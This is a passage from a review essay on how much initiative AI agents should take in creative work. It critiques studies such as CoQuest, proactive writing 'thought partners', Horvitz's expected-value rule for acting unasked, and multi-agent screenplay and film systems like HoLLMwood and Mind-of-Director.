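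The statistics also have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used Mann-Whitney tests, which assume two separate groups of people, but the same 20 people used both settings. For the survey, this mistake usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it probably did not create the gap in trust. It matters more for the question ratings, where the test treats several ratings by one person as independent.

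The survey also had five scales, and testing all five makes it more likely that at least one difference appears by chance. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which trust (p = 0.011) and felt creativity (p = 0.015) both narrowly miss. In the regression, the setting no longer had a significant effect on trust, though depth-first was associated with a higher mental load. I think the drop in trust is likely real but not firmly established.

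### Whether more initiative produced more ideas

In CoQuest, the setting with more AI initiative produced fewer questions than the setting with less, 228 against 276. Each click gave three questions in both settings, so the totals only reflect how often people clicked, about 76 times against 92. Lin and colleagues' survey has the effect on volume backwards when it cites CoQuest as evidence that boosting an agent's initiative "increases idea volume but erodes user satisfaction and trust".

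CoQuest doesn't show that initiative reduces the number of ideas either. Participants averaged 12 and 14.53 questions in the two settings, but Liu and colleagues report no test of the difference. These averages also imply 19 participants rather than 20. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, treating the two settings as separate groups, gives a t value of about 1.35. If there were no real difference between the settings, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. A paired test might give a stronger result, but the longer waits could still explain the difference.

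The misreading may come from CoQuest's abstract, which links processing delays to more questions. Seven participants started new questions while waiting for earlier ones, but the setting with the longer waits still had fewer questions in total.

The second half of the claim has better support. Trust was lower with depth-first, at least in the direct comparison. The closest evidence on satisfaction is that 12 of the 20 participants preferred breadth-first, since the survey had no satisfaction scale.

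### The virtual canvas

Lin and colleagues also write that a tool called Collaborative Canvas shows how "excessive AI-initiated suggestions can collapse the idea space" by flattening opinions during discussion. The study they cite, *AI and the Future of Collaborative Work* (He, Houde and colleagues, 2024), offers little support for this.

*Collaborative Canvas* (Gonzalez, Silva Moran and colleagues, 2024) describes AI features for a shared whiteboard where a group places virtual sticky notes. A user right-clicks, types a prompt and chooses how many notes the model should write. The notes appear in front of the whole group, or the user can generate them in a private scratchpad and drag the good ones to the whiteboard. Of the eight designers who tried the tool, most preferred the scratchpad because they could filter the notes before anyone else saw them.

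Gonzalez and colleagues describe the canvas as having "a completely reactive mode of operation", in which the model makes suggestions only when someone in the group calls on it. They leave for future research the question of when an AI should contribute without being asked.

In a study by He and colleagues, 17 professionals with experience of virtual ideation workshops used the canvas, mainly so the researchers could learn what they would want from such a tool. Participants liked the idea of AI helping to run a session and adding perspectives. They worried about losing human perspectives and critical thinking, and about damage to their reputation if the AI produced something harmful. They also wanted private spaces and clarity about who owned which content.

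The study's abstract describes participants' worry about losing human perspectives, but reports no measurement of how varied the ideas were. *DuoSketch* (2026), a later study of pairs designing with AI, also summarises the CoQuest study in terms of concerns about ownership and preserving human contributions. The participants may well have been right, but their worry doesn't show that the ideas became more alike.

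### When the AI speaks up in a group

Several of the same researchers at IBM later tested an AI that did speak without being asked. In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) built Koala, an agent that joins a group chat. The reactive version answered only when someone addressed it. The proactive version drafted replies to people's messages, scored how valuable each would be to the conversation, and posted those it rated highly enough. It still needed a human message to respond to, so it could not speak up when the chat had gone quiet.

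Small groups of IBM employees brainstormed without Koala, with a reactive version of it, and with a proactive version. They preferred having Koala in the group, but the proactive version left them feeling overwhelmed and interrupted. Houde and colleagues then improved its prompts, switched it to a newer model and added a settings panel. Returning participants found its contributions better timed and more on topic, and the controls very useful. At least part of the original complaint was therefore about bad timing and having no way to make the agent less proactive.

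A randomised experiment in *Fostering Innovation with Generative AI* (2025) compared human-only groups with groups in which an AI collaborator suggested ideas unasked. The AI was more innovative than the participants, but it did not significantly change how innovative they were. This is some evidence against unasked suggestions having a strong effect on people's own ideas in either direction, though a group's ideas can be innovative and still resemble one another.

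### Experiments on who leads

The best test of the claim about diversity comes from Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*. They randomly assigned 486 people to five conditions and asked them to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas, which avoids CoQuest's reliance on self-ratings. To measure diversity, the researchers converted each idea's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far that list was from the average of the others in its condition.

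| Condition | What the model did (GPT-4.1) | Quality | Diversity | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | Rewrote the person's short idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| Questions | Offered analogies, then asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Suggestions | Proposed alternatives and improvements | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | Responded to the person's prompts | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
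| No AI | Nothing | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |

The model-led ideas were rated best, much as the CoQuest setting with more initiative produced the better-rated questions. The model-led ideas were also the most alike, which supports the survey's claim about flattened ideas much better than the canvas study does. People could edit the model's version before submitting it, but in 90% of a sample of 20 model-led conversations, they accepted it without developing it further.

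The question condition also produced higher-quality ideas than having no AI, and its ideas were significantly more diverse than the model-led ones. Maier and colleagues call this condition "human-led", but the model chose what to ask, so it took much of what Chu-Carroll and Brown called dialogue initiative. The person kept the task initiative by developing the idea. An agent can apparently lead a conversation without making everyone's ideas more alike, though participants found this more tiring.

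The first experiment had a flaw. Model-led participants could write at most ten words before the model took over, which left most of the work to the model by design. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for British students, and everyone had the same limit of 15 words. Maier and colleagues also added a model-led version with several rounds, in which people chose among the model's proposals. Both model-led versions again improved quality. The one-step version again produced less diverse ideas than the question condition, but the version with several rounds did not differ from it significantly. Flattening therefore seems to depend on how the model leads as well as on whether it does. (Choosing among proposals did not make people feel that the ideas were theirs, however.)

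Maier and colleagues did not measure trust or the number of ideas. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted ideas in an experiment where 60 people listed arguments for a health claim. Those who used GPT-4 from the start produced fewer ideas than those who began alone, and their ideas overlapped more with the model's. But those who began alone had to write three ideas before they could use the AI, so any idea they added after that took their total above three. People in both groups also prompted the model themselves, so the experiment tested timing rather than initiative.

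The agent wrote every question counted in CoQuest, so the count doesn't measure people's own ideas. This matters because *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) reports that people's own performance may fall when they work with a model, even though the person and the model together do better than people alone.

The results on control are mixed too. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), 20 people developed ideas with a single agent and with a team of agents that had different roles and talked to one another. They rated their control higher with the team (5.80 vs. 4.40), even though some had to work to pull the agents "back on track". This suggests that more initiative from agents may not always mean less control for the user, although the two setups also differed in the number of agents.

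How people can restrain an agent also affects who comes up with ideas first. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied 18 pairs working with a proactive voice agent. When the agent was part of the conversation and the pair had no explicit controls, they had to manage it by talking, with phrases like "Hold up, Lisa". When it stayed in the background until invited, pairs often came up with their own ideas first, and the agent then remixed them.

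## Writing assistants that speak first

CoQuest's agent does nothing until a researcher clicks, but some writing assistants offer help before the writer asks. The most familiar is autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as someone types. Predicting those words is fairly easy because the text already on the page narrows the options. It is much harder to tell from half a paragraph whether the writer would like a counterargument, an example or no help at all. Two studies from 2026 tested assistants that attempt this.

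### Thought partners in a side panel

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a text editor in which writers set up their own AI "thought partners". The writer gives each partner a role, such as finding evidence or attacking an argument, and decides when it may step in by setting a trigger and a condition. The trigger is an event the editor can detect: a five-second pause, the end of a sentence followed by a second without typing, or a passage left selected for five seconds. The condition is a description in plain words, for example that a claim still has no evidence.

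When a trigger occurs, the program sends a small, fast model the writer's goal for the session, the draft, the cursor position and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes. The model checks the conditions and chooses zero, one or two partners. A small tag with a chosen partner's name then appears in a side panel, level with the cursor. If the writer keeps typing, the tag fades within 15 seconds. If she clicks it, she sees a sentence about what she seems to be doing, followed by a question. For the lighthouse story, a partner might note that the keeper has just lit the lamp and ask what he can smell. The writer can discuss the question, or press a button to have the partner write or revise text, and then accept or revert the change.

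The partner therefore chooses when to speak, while the writer judges what it offers and keeps authority over her draft. Zhang and colleagues recommend this separation for future systems.

Sixteen employees of a large software company used the editor for a week on texts they chose. They created 54 partners, 43 of them to help with thinking rather than wording. Most partners had all three triggers switched on, so writers used the conditions to control the timing more finely. The partners made 1,100 offers over 66 sessions, about one a minute.

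| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Led to an AI edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Writers most often ignored offers that came after a pause, which can mean that a writer is stuck or that she is thinking hard. Selecting a passage is a clearer sign that she wants help, but it is also close to a request, since it shows what she wants to work on. The agent did best when the writer had already taken some of the initiative.

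Participants rated the help 8.11 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.85 for timeliness. They had all used AI for writing before, and the study had no comparison with another tool, so these ratings don't show that proactive help is better than a chatbot. The partners also missed some opportunities to step in, and one participant remembered thinking, "That was a good time for one to like pop in."

### A person in the AI's place

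In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people, rather than an AI, infer what a writer needed. Their 30 participants worked in pairs. One outlined a story, and the other, the "wizard", played a proactive AI. The wizard could see the writer's face and screen and hear the writer think aloud. A language model drafted suggestions every ten seconds if the text had changed, and the wizard decided which to send. Wizards could edit the drafts or write their own suggestions, but they mostly just chose from the model's drafts.

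Each writer had two 45-minute sessions, in an order that varied between pairs. In completion mode, the suggestions were next sentences that writers could add to the draft with one click. In proposal mode, they were questions about where the plot might go, and clicking "Like" left the draft unchanged. Writers could also reject or ignore any suggestion.

The wizards sent a median of 12 suggestions per session, about one every four minutes. They looked for frowns and long pauses. One wizard waited until the writer was halfway through before trying to match the plot, and sent fewer suggestions after a run of rejections. Some writers still found the suggestions too frequent, and many suggestions arrived too late. One writer complained that by the time a plot twist appeared, she had already written past the point where it would have fitted.

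### Questions for children and sensors for pictures

Two earlier systems took initiative in more limited ways. *Colin* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a storytelling program that asks children questions at set points. A parent supplies a story and picks the characters, keywords and lesson. GPT-4 turns these into a four-part outline, which the parent can ask it to redo. Colin then tells the story aloud, stops after the second and third parts to ask the child about the plot, and works the answer into what follows. At the end it asks about the lesson, and the child can draw and tell a new story.

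Colin makes it difficult for the child to refuse. Its instructions tell the model to repeat a question if the child's answer doesn't fit the story. If the child strongly resists the whole activity, the model should patiently persuade them before repeating the question. The story must also convey its lesson whatever the child says. An adult novelist would probably not accept this, but Colin is a teaching tool, and the parent has already decided that the questions are good for the child.

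Twenty children aged 5 to 13 answered questions before and after a session. Their understanding of the story's key ideas and of the characters' inner responses improved significantly, and eight then invented a new story with the same lesson. But no comparison group heard the story without Colin's questions, so the children might have learned as much from listening alone.

ContextCam, a phone app for making pictures, has initiative over the content but not the timing. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCam*, describe how the user opens the app and asks for ideas, and it then collects five kinds of information: location, text on the screen, facial expression, weather and music. A model marks each as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For someone who stands smiling on a bridge in fine weather, listening to a song and texting a friend, it might choose 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which leaves out the text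 messages. The app bases two themes on this selection, and a third on a version with one item randomly added or dropped. The user picks a theme or types another, and can switch off any sensor. (Cai, Janaka and colleagues, in *PANDALens*, brought proactive help to travel writing, with an assistant on a head-mounted display.)

Sixteen people used ContextCam for three days, and in 92.9% of 240 conversations they picked a theme it suggested. That figure may overstate how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. The researchers had asked for about five pictures a day, so participants may often have had no particular picture in mind. Every participant also gave the app a theme, sketch or photo of their own more than eight times in 15 conversations. One, for example, asked for mountains at night and accepted a theme that combined his idea with a rock band, which ContextCam had added because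 rock music was playing.

The four systems divide the work as follows:

| | Thought partners | Story study with wizards | Colin | ContextCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Writer | Writer, from four themes | Parent | User |
| Who divides it into sub-goals? | Writer | Writer | Model, with the parent checking | Designers, through a fixed workflow |
| Who starts each step? | Writer, with offers from partners | Writer, with offers from the wizard | Colin | User, after which the agent proposes themes |
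| Who judges the result? | Writer | Writer | Parent beforehand, Colin during the story | User |
| Who can stop or undo it? | Writer | Writer | Mainly the parent, beforehand | User |

### A rule for speaking unasked

Horvitz derived a general rule for when a program should act without a request. His scheduling program, LookOut, estimated the probability p that a user reading an email wanted to schedule something. The program can act or not, and the user can want help or not, which gives four outcomes. If u is the value of an outcome to the user, A means that the program acts, G means that the user has the goal, and ¬ means "not", then the expected values are:

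Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Only the differences between outcomes matter. Let B be the benefit of wanted help, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let C be the cost of unwanted help, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a good suggestion saves the writer 6 minutes, while an unwanted one wastes 4 minutes as she reads it and regains her train of thought. The assistant should then speak when the probability that she wants help is above 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.4. Because a good suggestion saves more time than an unwanted one wastes, the assistant should sometimes speak even when she probably doesn't want help.

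The assistant can also ask first. Suppose that a question takes the writer 1 minute whatever she answers, and that the assistant then does as she says. Asking gains her 5 minutes if she wants help and loses her 1 minute if she doesn't, so if p is the probability that she wants help, the expected value of asking is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. The expected value of acting without asking is 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, and the value of silence is 0. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between 1/6 (about 0.17) and 0.75, because silence is better below that range and acting is better above it.

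| Probability that she wants help | Value of silence (minutes) | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −3 | Stay silent |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.4 | 5 | Act |

The less time a question takes, the wider the range in which asking is best. If a question took 2.4 minutes, the two thresholds would meet at 0.4 and asking would never be the best choice. If it took six seconds, the assistant should ask whenever p was between about 0.02 and 0.98. The fading tags in the thought-partner editor are quick questions of this kind, since a writer can decline one by continuing to type, so it is not necessarily a problem that writers ignored 58% of them. But writers opened only 36% of the offers that followed a pause. If opening a tag means wanting help, that rate is below the 0.4 threshold, and an assistant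 that inserted text after every pause would waste more time than it saved.

*Jarvis* (2026) offers some further support for asking first. Its speech agent joined group conversations, at first by just speaking and later by raising a virtual hand and waiting for permission. Ratings for not being intrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70. However, the hand-raising always came second, so part of the rise may come from people getting used to the agent.

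The harm and benefit of offering help also change from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If deep concentration raised C from 4 to 14 minutes, the threshold for acting would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. A user in a hurry may lose more by not getting help, which lowers the threshold. Timing matters even when the user wants help. LookOut's users spent longer on long emails before they wanted to see the calendar, so the program waited longer before offering it. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. If someone ignored LookOut's question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, although it stayed longer if the user said "hmm".

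### What the rule leaves out

The 6 minutes and the 4 minutes are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the real figures. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys research on when always-on assistants should intervene and organises it around the same rule. Research from 1999 to 2017 analysed the downsides of interruptions rigorously, but the assistants of the time could make little use of the results. Recent papers have capable agents but treat the downsides separately, with some penalising false alarms and others considering mental load, social awkwardness or computing demands. According to An, no work brings these together.

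Health apps have an advantage here because they can measure a validated outcome soon after each prompt. An app that encourages walking could decide at random whether to send each reminder and then count the user's steps. An finds no shared, validated outcome for open-ended help, so developers can't simply train an agent to maximise one. Typing speed would be easy to measure for a story, but it is a poor measure of help because a writer can type quickly for an hour and then discard the scene. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of timing typically mark one correct moment to speak.

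In its simple form, the rule also treats each decision separately. The tenth interruption in ten minutes probably disrupts the writer more than the first, even if the suggestions are equally good. Suggestions also become less useful when they are delayed, and the thought partners took about eight seconds to write theirs.

A deeper problem is that the rule depends on the writer already having a goal that the assistant can help or hinder, but a suggestion can change that goal. If an assistant proposes that the lighthouse keeper is a ghost, the editor may love the idea and save far more than 6 minutes, but she will no longer write the story she would have written alone. Under the rule, this would count as a success. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that proactive help may shape what writers notice and which directions they pursue, even when writers are free to ignore every suggestion.

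### Agency and ownership

In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) define perceived agency as how much a writer feels in control while using a system, and perceived ownership as how much she sees herself as an author of the result. In the story study by Yin and colleagues, writers reported more autonomy and ownership when the suggestions were questions than when they were finished sentences, but they also found the questions more mentally demanding and felt more time pressure. Participants in the experiment by Maier and colleagues also found the model's questions tiring.

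Across sessions, writers who credited the AI with a larger contribution or accepted more of its suggestions tended to feel less autonomous. But satisfaction was highest when the AI contributed a moderate amount.

Writers also disagree about what they want to own. Carrera and colleagues interviewed 18 writers and distinguished ownership based on style, ideas and effort. One writer in the story study felt that the work was still his after the AI had supplied some of the text, because "the core creative direction didn't change". A writer who cares most about her sentences would presumably have felt differently. Earlier research that Carrera and colleagues reviewed found that creative writers tend to value the form and language of their work, whereas academic writers value its ideas and content. Suggestions phrased as questions therefore protect some kinds of ownership better than others, because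 a question can give a writer the idea even if she writes every sentence herself.

Several design choices seem to help. The side panel and fading tags made suggestions easy to decline, and participants liked that unwanted ones disappeared. Participants also felt that questions left the decision to them, except when they lacked the knowledge to answer. One said that if she had missed something, the AI should tell her what it was. The separate button for AI edits let people take an idea without asking for an edit, although one participant thought the button should not always be there because people are "prone to just maybe always click it". When writers asked for an edit, they kept 84% of the generated text.

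Another option is to record where each piece of text came from, which increased writers' sense of agency and ownership in one study that Carrera and colleagues review. The assistant's appearance may matter too. Carrera and colleagues gave writers systems that worked identically but looked like a collaborator, a tool or a piece of magic. The collaborator version drew attention to the ideas the AI had contributed. Giving thought partners names and emojis might therefore weaken writers' sense that the ideas are their own, though nobody has tested this in the thought-partner editor.

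### Originality

Yin and colleagues tried to measure originality from the text itself. Every ten seconds they compared the newly added words with the story so far, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

D = Σ P(k) × log(P(k) / Q(k))

P(k) is word k's share of the new text, and Q(k) is its share of the earlier text. If "storm" makes up 1% of the earlier text and 10% of the new text, it adds 0.1 × log(10), or about 0.23, to the score. The researchers added up the scores after each suggestion and adjusted for length to get a session's "creativity gain". They then divided the gain by the AI's contribution, which they estimated from how similar in meaning the writer's next passage was to the suggestion. They call this ratio "AI-augmented inspiration".

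Sessions with a high ratio tended to combine a strong sense of autonomy with a large perceived contribution from the AI. Yin and colleagues take this to mean that suggestions work best when they prompt the writer's own ideas. This is plausible and fits what writers said in interviews, but the ratio is an awkward measure of inspiration because it also rises when a writer ignores a suggestion and writes about something unrelated. A sudden change of vocabulary can also be either a new idea or a digression.

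The measure also compares each story only with its own earlier text, so it can't show whether 15 writers with the same assistant produced similar stories. The study of thought partners didn't examine this either. The best evidence is still the experiments by Maier and colleagues, in which ideas became more alike when the model rewrote them in one step, but not when it asked questions.

### When the writer is stuck

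The case for initiative is strongest when a writer is stuck. To use a chatbot, she has to stop writing, work out what she needs and put it into words, which can be hard. One participant in the thought-partner study said, "I don't even know what question to ask." Help is likely to be welcome and very useful when she is stuck, so p and B are both high. In the story study, eight of the 15 writers said in interviews that the suggestions were especially helpful when they were blocked.

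Yin and colleagues also found that writers typed 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did on average over the session. They conclude that suggestions help people recover from being stuck. However, wizards looked for pauses when deciding what to send, and people usually start typing again after a pause. Because the session average includes the pauses, typing would probably look faster after a pause even without a suggestion. A study could separate the two effects by withholding suggestions at random during some pauses.

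An easy way to find out that a writer is stuck is to let her say so. One writer in the story study asked for suggestions out loud, and LookOut had an icon for calling it up directly. But a writer who hasn't noticed a problem won't know to ask. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues particularly valued prompts that appeared when she was "veering off track", a kind of help that is hard to ask for in advance.

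## Agent teams that write scripts and make films

Most of the writing assistants left the draft to a person, who could ignore every suggestion. Systems that produce whole screenplays and films give the draft to a team of agents, and they differ mainly in the stage at which a human takes part. *HoLLMwood* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, gives LLMs the roles of a writer, an editor and a cast of actors. The user supplies only a storyline of about 120 words, which the agents turn into a screenplay of around 5,000.

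### One scene in HoLLMwood

In one test storyline, people colonise distant planets by teleportation until whole colonies begin to vanish. Dr. Iris Nemo, a physicist, has to find them and outwit a malevolent entity in a parallel universe.

The Writer receives this storyline and returns three to six characters. The Editor receives the characters and the storyline, and returns advice. In this case, the advice was to explain why Max Carter, a stranded astronaut, became Iris's ally. The Writer added that Max wants to get home and keep his crewmates safe, and the Editor replied "None". The loop ends when the Editor gives that reply or after two rounds of advice, whichever comes first.

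In the first round of feedback on the outline, the Editor asked for a clear ending, among other things, and the Writer added a final confrontation. In the second, the Editor asked for more vivid description, and the Writer added a sixth plot point, which states that "vivid descriptions and visual imagery are used" throughout the story. The Writer had turned a note on style into a plot event. A human editor would probably have sent this back, but only two rounds were allowed, so no agent reviewed the outline again.

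The Editor has no part in the later steps. The Writer expands each subplot into a chapter, using the full text of the previous chapter but only an outline of earlier events. It then reduces the chapter to a list of events, each covering one character's behaviour. For a scene in Dr. Nemo's office, one event is "Max seeks clarification on what the entity wants."

The Actor playing Max receives this event, the scene heading, the character descriptions and whatever the other Actors have performed so far. It returns an action, a tone of voice and some dialogue. Max leans forward in his seat and says urgently, "Iris, I need to understand what this entity wants." Without Actors, the line was "What does it want, Dr. Nemo?" Whatever the Actor returns goes into the screenplay. It cannot request a different event, and no other agent can request a different line from it. The Actor only performs, although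 Lin and colleagues describe it as checking tone and consistency.

Mistakes made after the outline therefore go uncorrected. In the published example, the chapter for one subplot repeats the previous chapter word for word, including the entity's defeat. This may be a copying error in the paper, but Zhu and colleagues list repeated plots among the weaknesses of their screenplays, along with contradictions between distant parts of the text.

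### GPT-4 as the judge

Zhu and colleagues compared HoLLMwood with a simpler method in which a model designs characters, outlines the plot and writes each episode, without an Editor or Actors. GPT-4 wrote the 60 storylines for the comparison and also judged the results, using excerpts of about 1,500 words.

| Comparison | HoLLMwood or its fuller version preferred | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|
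| Against the simpler method, both using GPT-3.5 | 57.8% | 41.3% |
| Against the simpler method, both using GPT-4 | 83.0% | 16.5% |
| With and without Actors (GPT-4) | 75.1% | 24.1% |
| Outline after at most one round of advice, against none (GPT-4) | 93.3% | 5.0% |
| Outline after at most two rounds, against none (GPT-4) | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The first round of editing seems to provide most of the benefit. Length doesn't explain the results, since HoLLMwood's screenplays were shorter than the simpler method's when both used GPT-4 (4,620 words against 5,352).

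A bigger problem is that GPT-4 was both Editor and judge in the comparisons with the largest gaps, and its instructions for both roles mentioned coherence and interest. The Editor may have improved the outlines by the judge's standards rather than a reader's. No humans rated the screenplays, and a judge that sees only excerpts will miss contradictions between distant scenes.

### Five models and no editor

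In *CollabStory* (Venkatraman, Tripto and Lee, 2024), up to five LLMs from different developers wrote a story in a fixed order, with no editor or outline. Each model after the first received a summary of the story so far, in under 80 words, and the story's last sentence. It then wrote its share of the roughly 900-word story. No model could change what an earlier one had written or plan what a later one would write. The researchers produced 32,503 stories this way, partly to study how to detect text written by several models.

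In one of these stories, the hero holds up a golden trophy in front of a cheering crowd. After four more models have added their parts, the hero is still in front of the crowd and has lifted the trophy twice more. The parts fit together, but the plot barely advances.

The researchers' test of continuity suggests a similar weakness. They gave GPT-4o one part of a story and a possible next part, and asked whether the second was a good continuation. Their figures imply that GPT-4o accepted the true next part about 82% of the time, but also accepted a wrong part from the same story 57% of the time. Venkatraman and colleagues take the results to show that models can follow one another's plots. The results also suggest that GPT-4o would accept many of the parts in a different order, which would be odd if the plot were progressing.

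Adding authors did not make the stories significantly different from human ones on automatic measures such as readability and coherence, except for vocabulary richness. But the coherence score rises when sentences resemble each other, so a story that keeps returning to the same trophy could score well. Nobody compared CollabStory directly with a system that has an editor, so the effect of leaving the editor out is unknown.

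### A film crew with a virtual director

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-of-Director*, use agents for previsualisation, the rough version of a scene that filmmakers make to plan a shoot. The user types an idea, and the agents work in four stages:

S = g₁(I)

E = g₂(S)

B = g₃(S, E)

V = g₄(S, E, B)

I is the idea, S is the screenplay, E is the 3D set, B is the characters' positions and movements, and V is the video made after the agents plan the camera work. Each g is the work done at one stage.

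Unlike in HoLLMwood, the Actors can criticise the script. They comment on each act, the Screenwriter revises it, and a Director approves it or sends it back. Two Cinematographers independently propose camera shots and criticise each other's proposals, and the Director chooses. The game engine Unity then tests whether the camera would hit an object or lose sight of a character. If so, the Director has to adjust the shot. The agents get up to three rounds at each stage.

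The human decides on the idea, the agents make the decisions that follow, and the human can then edit the result on a timeline with tracks for the camera and for each character's movement, dialogue and face. The process takes about 25 minutes, whereas Nan and colleagues estimate that a traditional team of six to ten people needs three to five days.

Twelve film-school experts and 40 people with no filmmaking experience compared the agent team's scripts with scripts that a single model wrote in one go. The experts preferred the team's scripts in 80.8% of comparisons, and the others did in 75.2%. Experts rated the camera work 4.12 out of 5 with the team and 3.62 without it. The gain was small for the characters' positions (4.08 against 3.92).

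The share of camera movements that collided with objects fell from 9.6% with the single model to 2.1% with the team, but the single model had also worked without Unity's checks. Those checks may explain more of this drop than the Cinematographers' debate. The single model also had no chance to revise its work, while the team had several. One agent revising its own work for the same number of rounds as the team might have done nearly as well overall.

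Nan and colleagues' evaluation supports the agents' part of the work, but they report no test of people editing on the timeline, the only point at which the user judges anything.

### A creator advised by simulated viewers

CHIEF gives a person the job that Mind-of-Director gives to its virtual Director. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which starts from a script that the creator has written. It generates still images called keyframes and fills in eight-second clips between them. LLMs acting as viewers then comment on the results, each with a persona based either on 30 comments by a real YouTube user or on published film reviews. Another LLM sorts the complaints by urgency. The creator decides which ones matter and describes the changes in plain words. The system then rewrites its prompts, but it regenerates nothing without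 the creator's approval.

High-school students with no filmmaking experience used CHIEF to make a ten-minute film about EVA, an AI assistant that takes control of humanity. When a simulated critic complained of generic science-fiction tropes, the students decided for themselves how to fix the problem. They changed the confrontation at EVA's core from a scene in a blue-lit laboratory to a tense break-in under red light.

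The students wrote the story, decided when to ask for feedback and approved each change. The agents wrote prompts, produced the material and offered criticism that the students could reject.

At a school screening, 20 people rated an unrevised version 2.4 out of 5 and a version revised over several rounds 4.1. The result shows that revision helped, but not that human steering did. CHIEF also has an automatic mode in which a planning agent takes the creator's place, but the audience saw no film made that way.

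### Designing the shot before generating it

For *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026), He, Yu and colleagues interviewed ten people who make videos with AI. One could spend "an entire afternoon generating variations" to get a single scene right. Some of the less experienced knew what emotion they wanted but not which camera angle or framing would produce it.

The researchers' tool, CineAssist, turns the creator's intention into a design they can edit before the clip is generated. In one example, the creator uploads an image and asks the tool to make the character feel lonely. An agent asks what the audience should feel and how the shot should be paced, then writes a brief for the creator to confirm. Other agents propose up to three ways of filming it, drawing on a collection of 1,436 annotated film clips. The creator picks one and, in a 3D workspace, moves the camera back and up until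 the character looks small in his apartment. The tool's description of the shot changes from intimacy to isolation. A video model then generates the clip.

The human creator decides what the shot should express, which treatment to use and where to put the camera. The agents decide which questions to ask and which treatments to offer, so they still influence what the creator considers. The video model fills in whatever the design doesn't specify.

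In a blind test, 30 people compared 15 pairs of clips. Seedance 2.0 generated both clips in each pair from the same image and intention, one through CineAssist and the other directly. More than four-fifths of responses favoured CineAssist on each of three measures: how clearly the clip conveyed the intention, how well the camera work suited it, and overall preference. CineAssist's clips came from its automatically written shot scripts, apparently without any adjustment in the 3D workspace. The test therefore supports turning an intention into a shot plan, but provides little evidence about whether a person needs to edit the plan.

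Six experts also made five videos each with the complete tool and rated it positively. Some found moving the camera directly much clearer than rewriting prompts. CineAssist learns creators' habits and asks before applying them. When the experts compared videos made with and without their learned preferences for six new images, the tool matched their preferences 77.8% of the time, while guessing would be expected to match 50%.

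The five systems divide the work as follows:

| | HoLLMwood | CollabStory | Mind-of-Director | CHIEF (creator-driven) | CineAssist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | User, with a storyline | Researchers, with a story prompt | User, with an idea | Creator, with a script | Creator, with an image and a request |
| Who divides it into sub-goals? | Writer | Researchers, through a fixed workflow | Agents | Mainly the creator, through the script | Agents, with the creator choosing and editing |
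| Who starts each step? | Fixed workflow | Fixed workflow | Fixed workflow, with agents calling for revisions | Creator | Creator, with questions from an agent |
| Who judges the result? | Editor, up to the outline | Nobody | Director and game engine, then the user | Creator, advised by simulated viewers | Creator, after an agent has checked the plans |
| Who can stop or undo it? | User, if someone adds a pause between steps | Researchers, by discarding stories | User, on the timeline | Creator | Creator |

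### What a final choice can still change

A common recommendation is to let agents do the work and leave the final selection to a human, as in the medium level of the survey's colour scheme. Lin and colleagues also imagine a novel that agents plan and polish before a human editor "selects, tweaks, and sequences the final chapters". A check at the end takes little of the human's time and can stop bad work from reaching the public.

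However, it gives her much less control over what the work is like. Suppose the lighthouse story becomes a short film, and the editor receives four finished clips of the keeper climbing the stairs. She can choose one, trim it or reject all four, but she can't make the keeper older or have him stop halfway. If the agents have misread the story as horror, she can only choose the best horror clip or start again.

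How much the user can still change depends on what the agents deliver. A finished clip is a fixed series of images, but Mind-of-Director delivers a 3D scene in which the user can move the camera or change a gesture. Even then, some changes require more rework than others. A new camera angle affects only the shots (V), while a change to the screenplay (S) may require a different set (E), new movements (B) and new shots, because all three depend on the screenplay.

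CHIEF lets the creator replace one clip without remaking the film, but changing a keyframe affects two clips because each keyframe ends one clip and begins the next. A ten-minute film would need 75 eight-second clips, so a creator who chose the best version of each would make 75 decisions without changing the plot.

By final selection, whoever wrote the script and designed the shots has already made most of the decisions that shape the film. The editor still has authority, because she can refuse to release it.

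### Deciding early or choosing late

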